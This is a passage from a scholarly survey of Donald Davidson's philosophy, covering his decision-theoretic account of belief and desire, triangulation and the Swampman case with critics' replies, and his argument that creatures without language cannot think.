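Davidson deliberately left out sentences containing words such as "good" and "ought". He instead contrasted wanting the sentence "Poverty is eradicated" to be true with believing that it is true. A person can easily have one attitude without the other. He thought that starting from "It would be good if poverty were eradicated" tempts philosophers either to treat desire as a special kind of belief or to deny that evaluative sentences can be true or false.

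To get degrees of belief from preferences, one needs a fixed point on the desirability scale. Jeffrey used tautologies, sentences that are true whatever happens, such as "Tomorrow it will snow or it won't". Nobody is pleased or sorry to learn a tautology, so it has desirability 0. More generally, the surer people are of something, the less they value learning it. Davidson was practically certain that no meteor would strike him before he finished the paragraph he was writing, so learning that none had would have given him little satisfaction, however much he would have hated to be struck.

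A sentence S and its negation, not-S, are the two ways in which the tautology "S or not-S" could be true. The tautology's desirability is therefore the weighted average of theirs. Writing P(S) for the probability of S and des(S) for its desirability:

0 = P(S) × des(S) + (1 − P(S)) × des(not-S)

Solving for the probability gives:

P(S) = −des(not-S) / (des(S) − des(not-S))

Davidson applied this to the sentences "There is no nuclear war tomorrow" and "I find a quarter in the street tomorrow". He might want each to be true as much as the other, but he would mind enormously if the first were false and hardly at all if the second were.

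| Sentence | Desirability if true | Desirability if false | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no nuclear war tomorrow | 1 | −99 | 99 / 100 = 0.99 |
| I find a quarter in the street tomorrow | 1 | −0.01 | 0.01 / 1.01 ≈ 0.01 |

A 1 per cent chance of nuclear war tomorrow is alarmingly high, and a calmer person would have a figure much lower than −99 in the first row. The interpreter starts with only rankings, not figures, but rankings are enough for comparisons. If Kurt likes two sentences equally, likes both better than a tautology, and would be sorrier to find the first false than the second, then he thinks the first more probable. With many such comparisons, and some assumptions about how rich his preferences are, she can construct a scale.

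### A word for "not both"

The calculation requires the interpreter to recognise negations and tautologies before she understands a word of Kurt's language. Davidson showed how she could find both from preferences alone by using the connective "not both", which logicians call the Sheffer stroke. Suppose Kurt joins sentences with the word "zub". If "zub" means "not both", then "S zub S" means that S and S are not both true, so it denies S. "V zub (V zub V)" then means that V and its negation are not both true, which is a tautology.

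The interpreter can test this guess. A tautology's desirability is an average of the desirabilities of S and not-S, so S and not-S cannot both rank above it or both rank below it. She checks whether Kurt's rankings of S, "S zub S" and "V zub (V zub V)" follow this rule for every choice of S and V. If "zub" meant "and", "S zub S" would mean S, and the long sentence would mean V. Whenever Kurt preferred S to V, he would then rank both S and "S zub S" above the supposed tautology, and the guess would fail.

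Davidson's own test uses a more complicated sentence in place of V. He also required that the order of the joined sentences make no difference to Kurt, and that Kurt not be indifferent among all sentences of the form "S zub S". A connective that passes, if the truth of the whole depends only on the truth of the parts, can only mean "not both". (The version printed in "Expressing Evaluations" contains a slip that reverses the comparison with the tautology, but the 1980 essay has it right.)

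Logicians can define "not", "and", "or" and "if" from "not both", so the interpreter can now interpret those words too. She can calculate how probable and how desirable Kurt finds each of his sentences, but she still cannot say what any complete sentence means. To find out, she returns to the 1973 method of looking at what causes his beliefs, except that she can now also measure their strength. Kurt gives "Es regnet" a probability close to 1 in a downpour and a lower one when he cannot see well. If another of his sentences means that there is a patter on the roof, accepting it should make "Es regnet" more probable for him. In this way she can move from sentences about the weather to more theoretical ones, whose meaning depends largely on what Kurt treats as evidence for them.

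The order of the steps is logical. Nobody learns a language this way, and Davidson did not suggest that anybody does. He wanted to show that belief, desire and meaning depend on one another so closely that an interpreter must work out all three together, and that she can do so from evidence that presupposes none of them.

### How much the preferences settle

Ramsey's method gives each belief a single probability, and it measures values as a thermometer measures temperature, leaving only the zero and the size of the unit to be chosen. Jeffrey's method allows more variation in its measurements. Suppose that Kurt's preferences fit the first row of this table.

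| | Picnic goes ahead | Picnic is cancelled | Probability that it goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assignment | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Second assignment | 0.83 | −1.25 | 0.6 |

The second row fits them equally well. The weighted average is 0 in both rows, and adjusting all his other values and probabilities to match will reproduce all his preferences, provided that nothing is five or more times as bad for him as a cancelled picnic. But the two assignments differ on the kind of belief that the choice between the mountains was supposed to reveal. On the first, Kurt thinks the picnic is as likely as not to go ahead, and on the second he thinks it more likely than not.

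Davidson welcomed the slack because he expected something similar in the interpretation of language, where an interpreter can assign different meanings to a speaker's words by also adjusting the beliefs attributed to the speaker. The slack hardly weakens Davidson's case about plain beliefs. A sentence of which Kurt is certain has a probability of 1 on every permissible assignment, so the slack affects his opinion of the picnic more than his opinion that he is standing in the rain.

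Hattiangadi and Stefánsson raise a broader difficulty for deducing an agent's beliefs and desires from the physical facts with the help of decision theory. They argue that an interpreter using existing theories will fail to reach a single correct interpretation, or will have a method that does not apply to ordinary people, or will need information she cannot get. The picnic example shows how the first could happen. On the second, Harnay and Rème quote Davidson's own verdict that once he and his colleagues had defined preference by behaviour, decision theory became "eminently testable, and palpably false".

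This problem was less damaging to Davidson than to Lewis. Davidson never claimed to derive preferences from physics, and he admitted that preferring one sentence true to another is already a state of mind. He also thought that attitudes become less definite as a person's preferences become less orderly, so he could accept that real people fit the theory only roughly. The unified theory can still show how belief, desire and meaning constrain one another, but it does not show that an interpreter could recognise Kurt's preferences from his movements alone.

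### Wanting what anyone would want

So far, nothing in this procedure requires Kurt to want anything sensible. Decision theorists restrict the pattern of a person's preferences, but not what the person prefers. They rule out preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, but allow a consistent preference for ditchwater over all three. Davidson already took this approach in the 1950s, when he and his colleagues set out in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value* to define "necessary formal conditions for rational choice".

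Suppose a man in the nuclear war example has preferences that are the reverse of everyone else's. He gives "There is no nuclear war tomorrow" a desirability of −1 and its negation a desirability of 99. By Jeffrey's formula, the probability he assigns to there being no war is −99 / (−1 − 99), which is 0.99, the same as before. The reversal doesn't change his other degrees of belief either, and his preferences still pass the test for "not both". An interpreter could work through every step, learn his language, find him right about the rain and the coffee, and conclude that he is well informed and wants a nuclear war.

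Davidson needed a further premise to exclude such a person, and he supplied one near the end of "Expressing Evaluations".

1. The objects of a person's beliefs and values are what cause them.
2. An interpreter can identify those objects only by finding things that affect both her and the other person.
3. She must therefore take the other person to think and want much the same as she does in response to the same things.
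4. So people who can understand each other share many of their most important values, and they can disagree about others only against this background.

Davidson thought that a creature would have no thoughts at all if nobody could, even in principle, match its values with their own, so he was not asking interpreters to pretend to agree out of politeness. He allowed for plenty of disagreement over particular things, and in 1986 he added that preferences can perhaps depart further than beliefs from what an interpreter finds reasonable.

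The first premise is much more plausible for beliefs than for values. Rain causes the stranger outside the window to believe that it is raining, and his belief is about the rain. The rain also causes him to want to be dry, but being dry did not cause the desire. So at most, similar circumstances cause people to want similar things, which is a looser connection than the one between the rain and the belief.

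The lover of catastrophe also casts doubt on the second premise. Once the interpreter has learned from the causes of his beliefs which of his sentences means that there is a war, she can see that he wants that sentence to be true without wanting a war herself. Davidson could reply that this puts the steps in an artificial order, because she has to work out his beliefs, desires and meanings together. But reversing all his preferences would leave his beliefs unchanged, so the mutual dependence of beliefs, desires and meanings does not rule out reversed values. Anscombe's requirement that people see some good in whatever they want might rule them out, but that claim about desire comes from neither decision theory nor the causal premise.

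Even if the argument works, it establishes only agreement, not correctness. Davidson could appeal to beliefs' causal connection with the world to argue that what people agree on in the plainest cases is also true. In 1984 he offered nothing as definite for value. He argued in "The Objectivity of Values" (1995) that values can be true or false, and much of the later criticism of his view of desire concerns that essay.

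### Two buyers and one house

"The Interpersonal Comparison of Values" (1986) applies the same idea to a problem in economics. A woman owns a house that two people want to buy, and she would like to know who wants it more. She can find out how each buyer ranks the house against other things and measure the differences, but each buyer's measurements have their own arbitrary unit. If the house is worth 10 to one buyer and a flat is worth 4, multiplying both numbers by 100 leaves every prediction about that buyer's choices unchanged. No behaviour seems to show whether one buyer's 10 is more or less than the other's.

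Davidson considered several ways to compare how much different people want things. The philosopher Frederic Schick proposed giving every person's best option the same number, and likewise every person's worst. Davidson replied that this is a decision to treat people equally, which may be fair but doesn't show how much they want things. The economist John Harsanyi thought that comparisons could be factual. He argued that it is bad science to suppose that two people who are alike in every observable way get different amounts of satisfaction from the same situation. Davidson answered that this principle applies only where there is evidence for the thing in question. One worker may accept lower wages than another because he is stronger and tires less easily, but an observer can explain this from each man's own preferences, and putting those preferences on a common scale would explain nothing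 more.

Davidson himself answers that the owner of the house already has a basis for comparison before she asks her question. To credit the buyers with desires at all, she had to interpret them with her own sentences, whose meaning depends on the part they play in her own thoughts, feelings and actions. If one of these sentences is to express what a buyer wants, it cannot play a completely different part in the buyer's life than it does in hers. The same sentence can also be the object of both belief and desire, so she has to fit a buyer's beliefs and desires to her own at the same time. Sometimes the fit is poor, and she may have to interpret a sentence that a buyer accepts and is glad of by one that she accepts and hates. But such cases must be exceptions, and her own central values provide a standard that she did not choose and has already applied to both buyers.

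Davidson distinguished this from two more familiar ideas. The owner does not have to imagine herself in a buyer's place, since he thought the question of what one would prefer if one were somebody else had no clear sense. She also does not have to be generous about other people's motives, a choice she can make only after she has understood them. He offered no formula for difficult cases.

The argument does not solve the economists' problem. It gives the owner a reason to think that both buyers want shelter, comfort and a good price, as she does, but it does not explain how she can learn from this how strong each desire is. Two people can want the same house for the same reasons, and rank it in the same place among the same alternatives, without this settling who wants it more. Davidson's complaint against Harsanyi, that a common scale explains no further behaviour, applies equally to a scale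 based on the owner's own values. He acknowledged that such a scale adds no explanatory power, and said that the basis for comparison comes from the process of working out what the buyers prefer. But the process he had described in 1980 and 1984 gives her each buyer's preferences without a common unit.

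## Triangulation and the causes of thought, 1982–2020

The owner of the house can match the buyers' sentences with her own only if she can tell which object or event each buyer is responding to, just as Kurt's interpreter has to tell the rain from the sprinkler. In 1973 Davidson left this to the interpreter's judgement. From 1982 he went further, arguing that a person who had never interacted with anyone else would have no thoughts for an interpreter to discover.

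Davidson used "triangulation" for the relation between two creatures and a thing they both respond to. James, in *Triangulating Triangulation*, quotes Davidson's description of it as the "mutual and simultaneous responses of two or more creatures to common distal stimuli", along with their responses to each other. Distal stimuli are things in the world, such as a table, while proximal stimuli are what happens at the sense organs, such as light striking the eye.

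### A man bolted to the earth

Surveyors use triangulation to find the distance to something they cannot reach. A surveyor measures a 100-metre baseline along a river bank and, from each end, the angle between the baseline and the line of sight to a tree on the far bank. One angle gives only the tree's direction, but both angles and the baseline together give its distance. If both angles are 45 degrees, the tree is 50 metres from the baseline, and if both are 60 degrees, it is about 87 metres away.

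In "Rational Animals" (1982), Davidson imagined being bolted to the earth. He would know the direction of many objects but not their distance, so he thought the question of where they were would have no content for him. He believed that the concept of objectivity, the understanding that things may not be as one takes them to be, depends on a similar triangulation. It requires two creatures, and their shared language forms the baseline between them. Each learns to distinguish the world from a view of it by finding that the other has a different view.

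Davidson thought that nobody could have beliefs without some idea of how things are apart from what they believe. Someone who believes there is a coin in his pocket and is surprised to find the pocket empty realises that his earlier belief was wrong, so he must have this idea. Davidson concluded that creatures without language have no beliefs, a claim many critics have disputed.

Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, points out that Davidson offered the comparison with surveying in place of a proof. The comparison is also awkward because a surveyor can walk from one end of the baseline to the other without help. The man bolted to the ground in Davidson's comparison therefore needs the ability to move, not a companion.

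### A child, an adult and a table

In "Epistemology Externalized" (1991) and "Three Varieties of Knowledge" (1991), Davidson also used triangulation to complete the causal premise. He now stated the premise more exactly, as the claim that the content of a plain thought depends on what has typically caused thoughts like it. It still needed an account of what those typical causes are.

Suppose a small child says "table" whenever she is looking at a table. A carpenter made the table, light bounced off it into her eyes, and signals travelled from her eyes to her brain. Events of all these kinds help cause her to say the word nearly every time she says it. Even if she is responding to the object in front of her, that object is brown, flat and wooden as well as being a table. Verheggen (2017), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, distinguishes two problems. The distance problem is how to determine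 which point on the causal chain the child's word is about, and the aspect problem is how to determine which feature of the thing at that point it is about.

In "The Second Person" (1992), Davidson brought in an adult who is watching the child. His solution has four steps.

1. The adult finds the child's responses similar. She may say "table" loudly, sleepily or with her mouth full, but the adult hears the same word.
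2. The adult also finds tables similar.
3. The child's similar responses come when there are tables in front of her, so she too seems to find tables similar.
4. One line runs from the child towards whatever prompts her response, and another from the adult towards whatever prompts the adult's. The cause that matters is where the lines meet, at the table.

A third line joins the child and the adult, because each notices the other's response and comes to connect it with tables. The table below lists some possible causes of the child's response and whether the adult shares them.

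| Possible cause of the child's saying "table" | Does it also lie behind the adult's response? |
|---|---|
| Stimulation of the child's eyes | No |
| The light that travels from the table to the child | No, different light reaches the adult |
| The table | Yes |
| The table's brown colour | Yes |
| The carpenter's work | Yes |

The adult's presence rules out the first two causes, but not the last two. Further occasions can help rule out the colour. If the child also says "table" in front of a white table, and says nothing in front of a brown dog, she is probably not responding to brown. Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, compares this to the methods of the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who advised investigators to look for what is present whenever an effect occurs and absent whenever it does not. But Mill's methods do not require a second person to be responding as well.

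Animals can triangulate too. In "Externalisms" (2001), Davidson described two lionesses hunting a gazelle, each watching both the gazelle and the other lioness and adjusting her own movements. He thought this justified saying that they were responding to the gazelle and not to events in their own eyes, but he did not think it gave them the concept of a gazelle. In "What Thought Requires" (2001), he again treated this primitive triangulation as necessary for thought but not sufficient.

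### How the child finds out that she can be wrong

After some practice, the child expects to see a table when the adult says "table", and the adult has the same expectation of her. One day she looks across a room at a folding screen with a table painted on it and says "table". The adult, standing beside the screen, says "no", and for the first time their responses differ. In "The Emergence of Thought", an essay of the late 1990s, Davidson wrote that the possibility of error comes in when such an expectation fails. The child can walk up to the screen, try to put her cup on the table and find that it is canvas. She now has a use for the idea that something looked like a table to her but was not one.

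In "Epistemology Externalized" Davidson insisted that only communication can provide the concept of objectivity, because anyone who has that concept must be aware of sharing a world with others. He did not think a failed expectation was enough. One lioness may turn left when the other expects her to turn right, but they cannot ask which of them was wrong about the gazelle.

Most commentators have found two separate arguments here, one about what fixes content and one about the concept of objectivity. In *Donald Davidson's Triangulation Argument* (2016), written with Robert Myers, Verheggen combined them. She set out the combined argument again in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller* (Verheggen, 2020). Its main steps are these:

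1. What typically causes a plain thought helps to determine its content.
2. Any cause resembles others in endless ways, and nothing in a lone creature's responses picks out the resemblance that matters.
3. The creature must therefore treat some causes as similar and others as different.
4. To do so, it must distinguish causes that are similar from causes that only seem similar to it, and this takes the concept of objectivity.
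5. People who talk to each other can make this distinction, because they can disagree and then settle the matter in a way that depends on neither person's say-so. A lone creature has only its own say-so.
6. So only a creature that has talked with another about things around them can have thoughts.

Suppose the child now says "table" in front of an upturned crate with a cloth over it, and the adult says "no, a crate". They can both see what it is, so they agree on the facts, but they need to work out whether "table" covers anything people put cups on or only furniture made for the purpose. According to Verheggen, the child learns in the same conversations both what her word covers and that she can misapply it.

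Davidson's view differs from the best-known account of how surroundings fix meaning. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. He argued that "water" has a different meaning there, and that it already did in 1750, when nobody on either planet could have told the liquids apart. Davidson saw no reason why chemical structure had to be the similarity that mattered. Verheggen explains that, for Davidson, the relevant similarity could be that the liquids are drinkable and odorless, if speakers went by those features. His view therefore leaves less room for widespread error. If some wells on Earth had contained the other liquid in 1750, people would have been wrong to call it water on Putnam's account, but on Davidson's the word may have covered both liquids.

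### Which beliefs must be true?

With the common cause in place, Davidson's argument for largely true belief no longer needs an omniscient interpreter.

1. The belief that there is a table here gets its content from situations in which the child and others responded alike to a table and to each other.
2. In those situations there was a table, so the belief was true.
3. The child's other beliefs get their content from their connections with beliefs of this kind.
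4. Therefore anyone who has beliefs at all has many true beliefs about the objects and events around them.

The conclusion covers what people say and think about things they can see, hear and touch. Davidson's example sentences were "Mama", "Doggie", "Red" and "Fire". The argument does not cover beliefs about gods, bacteria or the causes of inflation, except that people must have some plain beliefs right before they can have views on those subjects. It also does not require people to learn every word by triangulating. A child may learn "walrus" from a book, and Verheggen allows that someone could mean table by "table" without ever having triangulated on a table, if that person had learned other words this way.

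Even within this range, the guarantee applies to plain beliefs as a whole, not to each kind of plain belief. Suppose the child learns "snake" from three snakes that her father points out, and later mistakes twenty sticks for snakes. Most of her beliefs that she is seeing a snake are false. They are still beliefs about snakes, because she learned the word from snakes, and she is still right about the path, the grass and her father. A typical cause is therefore the one that gave the word its use, which need not be the most frequent one. Davidson needs triangulation to say which cause that was.

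Davidson went further in "Three Varieties of Knowledge", arguing that people know their own minds, other minds and the world around them, and that none of these kinds of knowledge could exist without the others. Sosa (2003), in *Davidson's Epistemology*, compares the reasoning to Kant's and calls it a transcendental argument, one that reasons from the fact that people have thoughts to what must be true for thought to be possible. If the argument works, the contents of a person's mind entail something about the world outside it. Ludwig notes that the step from truth to knowledge needs more support, because a belief can be true without amounting to knowledge.

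### Swampman

In "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in what sounds like English, moves into his house and seems to write articles on radical interpretation. Nobody can tell the difference. Davidson held that Swampman nevertheless has no thoughts and means nothing by the sounds he makes. He cannot recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them. He also does not mean house by "house", because he never learned to make that sound in the presence of houses, or in any other way.

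In the same essay, Davidson compares having a belief about houses to having sunburn, because he thought both depend partly on what caused the state. Two patches of skin may be alike in every detail, but only the one the sun burned is sunburnt. If the content of a simple thought is what has typically caused such thoughts, a creature with no past has no simple thoughts, and it has not triangulated with anybody either.

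Davidson's denial that Swampman has thoughts is hard to combine with his earlier method. A radical interpreter could apply the whole procedure of 1973 and 1980 to Swampman, and it would work perfectly, so if a speaker only has to be interpretable, Swampman qualifies. Ludwig argues that people judge which concepts somebody has by what that person can do now, not by how he came to be able to do it. Philosophers also disagree about whether Davidson changed his mind. Verheggen thinks that Davidson had always required a history of dealings with the world, and that a speaker must actually have been in communication with others. Davidson could keep his claim that meaning is public by counting Swampman's origin as part of the evidence, since anyone present could have seen it. But he would then have to admit that everything a creature does and would do may not settle what it thinks.

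Swampman could acquire thoughts over time. He starts talking with Davidson's friends that afternoon, and after enough conversations about houses, his word "house" should gain a typical cause of its own. Davidson's account does not specify exactly when this would happen.

If Swampman does have beliefs from the start, many of them are false, such as his beliefs that he was a student at Harvard and that he has written about Quine. Most of his beliefs about what he can see could still be true, including his belief that there is a tree in front of him, so he would not be massively mistaken about plain matters. He would, however, show that a belief can be about trees without a history of responding to trees, and Davidson would lose his reason for saying that such beliefs must mostly be true.

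### Two people watching television

Ludwig accepts that a lone creature's responses have too many causes, and argues that adding a second creature hardly helps. He imagines two people watching the news on television who both cry out at the same moment. Both cries result from the light in front of the screen, the picture on the screen, the signal in the cable, the camera in the studio and an event in another country. Adding the second viewer rules out only causes in or near the first viewer's body. The two viewers share every cause further back, just as the child and the adult share the carpenter's work as a cause.

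Davidson suggested in a later essay that the relevant cause is the nearest one both people share. When two people watch the news together on television, that cause is the light in front of the screen, but they are talking about the news. Ludwig credits Verheggen with noticing this problem too. Watching together every evening does not solve it, because similar broadcasts reach both viewers by similar routes each time.

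The same difficulty arises in grouping causes. The child's responses fit the hypothesis that "table" applies to tables, but they fit equally well the hypothesis that it applies to anything that is either a table or a horse on an iceberg, since she has never seen a horse on an iceberg. The adult has never seen one either, so their agreement cannot rule out the second hypothesis.

Davidson answered this in "Epistemology Externalized" by saying that evolution has built people to find tables similar, and to find a child's utterances of "table" similar. Ludwig agrees that interpreters rely on what strikes them as similar, but denies that Davidson is entitled to say so. Davidson wanted publicly observable facts, described without mentioning minds or meanings, to be enough to fix what a creature thinks, but what strikes the interpreter as similar is a fact about the interpreter's mind. It may also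 be a poor guide to other creatures, which may sort their surroundings by smell or by magnetic fields.

Davidson might reply that a tendency to respond alike to tables is an observable fact about a body, like a tendency to sneeze at pepper. That seems right, but the child has this tendency whether or not the adult is in the room. If such tendencies can rule out the horse on the iceberg, they can do so for a lone creature, and if they cannot, the adult's tendencies do not help. Another possible reply is that content is always somewhat indefinite and two people need only narrow it down a little. This is no better because, as Ludwig observes, a lone creature's thoughts could be indefinite in the same way and still be thoughts.

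Ludwig's objection to the argument about objectivity returns to the surveyor's walk. A walker sees a man standing on a hillside, comes closer, and two minutes later sees a small withered tree in the same place. A tree could not have replaced the man in that time, so one of the two beliefs must be false. The walker has gained two views of the same hillside without anyone else's help. Ludwig also doubts that having the concept of objectivity requires actual conversation. Having a concept is an ability, and people can have abilities they have not yet used. If so, a creature that was ready to talk could have the concept before it met anyone.

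### Robin and Friday

Verheggen's combined argument partly answers these objections. Other ways to acquire the concept of objectivity may be conceivable, but a creature outside conversation can't use them if it has no definite thoughts to begin with. Ludwig replied in 2020 with a new case, in which sand, sea water and coconuts on a beach come together by a physical accident to form Robin, an exact duplicate of an ordinary English speaker. Like Swampman, Robin has no past, and she is also alone. She seems to build a shelter, light fires and pick blackberries. A few days later she returns to find the bush bare, and makes sounds like those of an English speaker complaining that an animal must have eaten the rest. She lays out stones on the beach in the shape of the word "HELP".

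On a second island, another Robin appears on one side and a man called Friday, who came into being in the same way, appears on the other. They meet and become inseparable. One day they come to a bare bush. Robin makes the sounds for saying that they picked berries here last week, since she remembers the rock shaped like a duck's head. Friday makes the sounds for saying that she is wrong and that the rock by last week's bush was shaped like a rabbit. Is there anything on the second island, missing from the first, that settles what these two think?

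The obvious interpretation of the solitary Robin treats her as an English speaker. But if some wildly different interpretation also fits everything she does and would do, nothing decides between the two. Friday, taken alone, would have such an alternative too. When he and Robin meet, their ordinary interpretations fit together, and Ludwig sees no reason why the strange ones should not. In that case, what they think is as undecided when they are together as when each is alone. If Robin's behaviour is instead enough to settle what she thinks, Friday isn't needed to settle it.

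Ludwig does not prove that the strange interpretations would fit together, but the step is plausible because an interpretation of the solitary Robin already has to cover what she would say if she met someone like Friday. Their meeting turns some of those possible remarks into actual ones, but it does not obviously create a new kind of evidence. Ludwig thinks Davidson could escape the problem by giving up very little. Davidson could drop the claim that a thinker must already have talked with others, and say only that a thinker must be able to.

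### Is Verheggen's reply circular?

Verheggen answers that Ludwig is comparing the wrong things. He describes the behaviour on the two islands from outside, without assuming that it means anything, and asks whether the pattern settles what the islanders think. She agrees that it does not on either island. An outsider could not interpret even Robin and Friday without joining their conversation. On her reading, Davidson never promised to derive meanings from facts that don't involve meaning, so the account has to be given "from within" and explain how speakers themselves come to distinguish correct uses of their words from incorrect ones.

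Verheggen therefore begins by granting thoughts to the solitary Robin and asks whether she could discover that those thoughts might be wrong. Faced with the bare bush, Robin may decide that it is the same bush and something has eaten the berries, or that she took a wrong turning. Verheggen holds that whichever Robin decides will count as right, because nobody else has a say. Robin then cannot form the idea of being wrong, so by the earlier steps she has no thoughts after all. Friday and his companion, by contrast, have to settle their dispute in a way that neither controls.

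In the 2017 collection *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, Verheggen had already admitted that this account is circular, since it explains meaning by describing people who already mean something. She denied that the circle was vicious. She seems to be right, because she offers only necessary conditions for meaning, and a necessary condition may mention the thing it is a condition of. For example, it is true and informative to say that a marriage requires two people who consent to marry, even though this uses the idea of marriage to state one of its conditions.

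The argument that conversation is necessary needs more than this, because it must explain why Robin fails where the pair succeed. Once Robin has thoughts, her decisions do not obviously count as right just because she makes them. She can look for the duck-shaped rock, and if she wrongly decides that some berry is safe to eat, she will get sick. Verheggen could say that Robin must then decide what the rock or the illness shows, but so must the pair, and they can agree on a mistake, as the linguist and the villager did about the wooden rabbit. If the world can correct Robin and Friday when they agree, it should be able to correct Robin when she is alone. Verheggen might answer that Robin's later observations have no definite content and so cannot correct anything, but that answer would be viciously circular, because it assumes what Verheggen set out to prove.

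Verheggen's refusal to reduce meaning to something else does not free her from answering Ludwig's question either. Davidson held that there can be no mental difference without some physical difference. The islands do differ physically, since only one has Friday on it, but Verheggen still has to explain why Friday's presence makes the difference between thinking and not thinking.

Ludwig and Verheggen also disagree about the argument's starting assumption. Ludwig asks why Davidson may assume that something other than thought itself determines what thoughts are about. Davidson's reason was that language is public, but this applies to thought in general only if all thought requires language, which he needed the assumption to show. Verheggen replies that philosophers should not be too quick to accept it as a brute fact that thoughts are about things. That is a good reason to look for an explanation,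 but it does not show that there is one.

The argument that beliefs are largely true needs the causal premise and some way to single out the table from the other causes of the child's word, but it does not need Verheggen to be right in this dispute. If the child's own responses can single out the table, her plain beliefs will mostly be true for the reason Davidson gave, and the adult helps her but she could think without one. If neither the child alone nor the child and adult together can single it out, her belief has no definite content, and nobody can say whether it is true.

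### Burge and the lone perceiver

The American philosopher Tyler Burge thinks that one creature's perceptual system is enough. Verheggen quotes his 1986 remark that thoughts about water depend partly on "normal relations" between a person and the environment, and complains that Burge does not say which relations are normal. Burge gave a much fuller answer in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), drawing on the scientific study of perception.

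He relied especially on perceptual constancies. A table one metre wide takes up about 28 degrees of the child's field of view from two metres away, but only about 14 degrees from four metres. The image in her eye shrinks by half as she backs away, but the table does not appear to shrink, because her visual system also uses cues to distance. Her perceptual state stays the same while the proximal stimulus changes, so it tracks the table's actual width. Similar processes keep the table looking brown at noon and at dusk, although the light it reflects is different. This gives a reason, which does not involve another person, to say that she perceives the table's width and colour and not the light at her eyes.

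Constancies also help with the aspect problem. The child perceives size through a process that compensates for distance and colour through a different one that compensates for lighting, and neither process tracks the carpenter. Burge adds that the content of a creature's perceptual states depends partly on how its ancestors dealt with the sizes, shapes and movements that mattered to their lives. A replica with no ancestors, such as Swampman or Robin, remains a difficult case for him too.

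Burge denies that perception requires the concept of objectivity. A perception can be accurate or inaccurate even if the perceiver has no idea of accuracy, and he attributes perception of this kind to some insects and spiders. Davidson would answer that tracking a thing is not the same as judging that it is there, and that only judgements have the kind of content he was trying to explain. Verheggen similarly distinguishes responding to distal things from having concepts of them, but she departs from Davidson on the distance problem because she does not think creatures need a partner to respond to such things.

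Burge's argument about distance is stronger than Davidson's, and even Davidson's defender concedes the point. But Burge's account of the child's word is less complete. She can see without anyone's help that something flat, brown and a metre wide is in front of her, but she can't see that it is a table and that the equally flat and wide crate beside it is not. That difference depends on what people make such things for and what they call them, and she has to learn it from the adult.

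## Animals without language and machines that converse, 1973–2026

Burge credits some spiders with perception, but perceiving a fly falls short of believing that there is a fly. Davidson argued in "Rational Animals" (1982) that a creature without language has no propositional attitudes, so a dog barking at a tree neither believes that a cat is up there nor wants to catch it. If he was right, his conclusion that plain beliefs are mostly true does not apply to dogs, apes or young infants, because they have no beliefs. He later concluded that a machine could in principle think, but that holding a good conversation would not prove that it did.

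Davidson said he had given at least ten talks called "Why Animals Can't Think" before he wrote the essay. He admitted that the title was tendentious, because his claim was about creatures without language, whatever their species. He also saw no reason to be less kind to creatures without thoughts than to creatures with them.

### The dog under the oak

The American philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog chasing a neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak but swerves at the last moment and disappears up a maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve, rears up against the oak and barks into its branches. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm held that they would very likely be right.

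The oak happens to be the oldest tree nearby, and Davidson first asked whether the dog believes that the cat climbed the oldest tree. A person could believe that the cat went up the oak without believing this, because she might not know the oak's age. A belief report can thus change from true to false when it describes the same tree differently, a feature philosophers call opacity. In the dog's case, nothing seems to determine which descriptions would keep the report true.

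Malcolm's defenders could say that the report only identifies the tree, not how the dog thinks of it. Davidson replied that the dog must think of it in some way. If the dog thinks of it as a tree, it should have many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. No particular belief on this list is required, but if a creature has no beliefs of this kind, an observer has no reason to say that its belief is about a tree.

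This shows that the word "tree" may fit the dog's state of mind badly, but not that the dog has no belief, since the dog might sort the things in the garden in ways that no English word matches. Davidson concluded only that there probably cannot be much thought without language. The philosopher Adina Roskies argues in *Davidson on Believers* (2015) that the opacity of attitudes does not show that they need language. Sentences can express this opacity, but attitudes would need language only if nothing else could make them opaque. Even if thought requires something like sentences, these could belong to an inner code in the brain, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor has argued, and a creature could have such a code without being able to speak.

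People also explain what dogs and frogs do by crediting them with beliefs and desires, and often have no better explanation. Davidson agreed that this justifies the practice, but not that it shows the animals have beliefs. He imagined an observer who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles and might have no better way to explain a missile's path than to say that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane and believed that turning would help. But the missile moves that way because its designers had the desire and beliefs that the observer attributes to it. Davidson conceded that dogs behave much more like people than missiles do, so to deny that dogs think, he had to explain what language provides that thought requires.

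### Surprise

His main argument has three premises.

1. Every propositional attitude requires a background of beliefs. A dog that wants to catch the cat must have beliefs about cats.
2. A creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, which is the idea of a state that can be true or false.
3. A creature has the concept of belief only if it has language.
4. Therefore a creature without language has no beliefs, desires or other attitudes.

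Davidson supported his claim that belief requires the concept of belief by appealing to surprise, such as his surprise at finding a coin missing from his pocket. A loud bang can startle a creature that has no beliefs, but a surprised creature must notice that what it now thinks differs from what it thought before, which requires a belief about a belief. Davidson held that a creature must have many beliefs to have any, and he claimed that any creature with that many must be open to surprises of this kind.

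Malcolm had drawn a similar distinction, but he thought that the dog could believe that the cat was in the oak without language, and needed language only to be aware of believing this. Davidson thought that a creature could have beliefs only if it could also think about them.

The philosopher Donald Weiss invented a harder case than the dog. Arthur, a kind of superdog from another planet, hatches on Earth and grows up alone while people watch through one-way mirrors. One day he finds a shiny metal and tries to shape it by heating and hammering it, but it will not bend. He tries again more carefully and fails. He paces, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and hammers the hot metal into shape. Weiss took this as strong evidence that Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs.

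Davidson agreed that if Arthur is surprised, then he has beliefs and can reflect on them. But Arthur has never met or talked to another creature, so by Davidson's argument he cannot be surprised, whatever he does. Davidson objected that Weiss's description of the scene begged the question, but he offered no other account of what Arthur was doing for those fifteen minutes.

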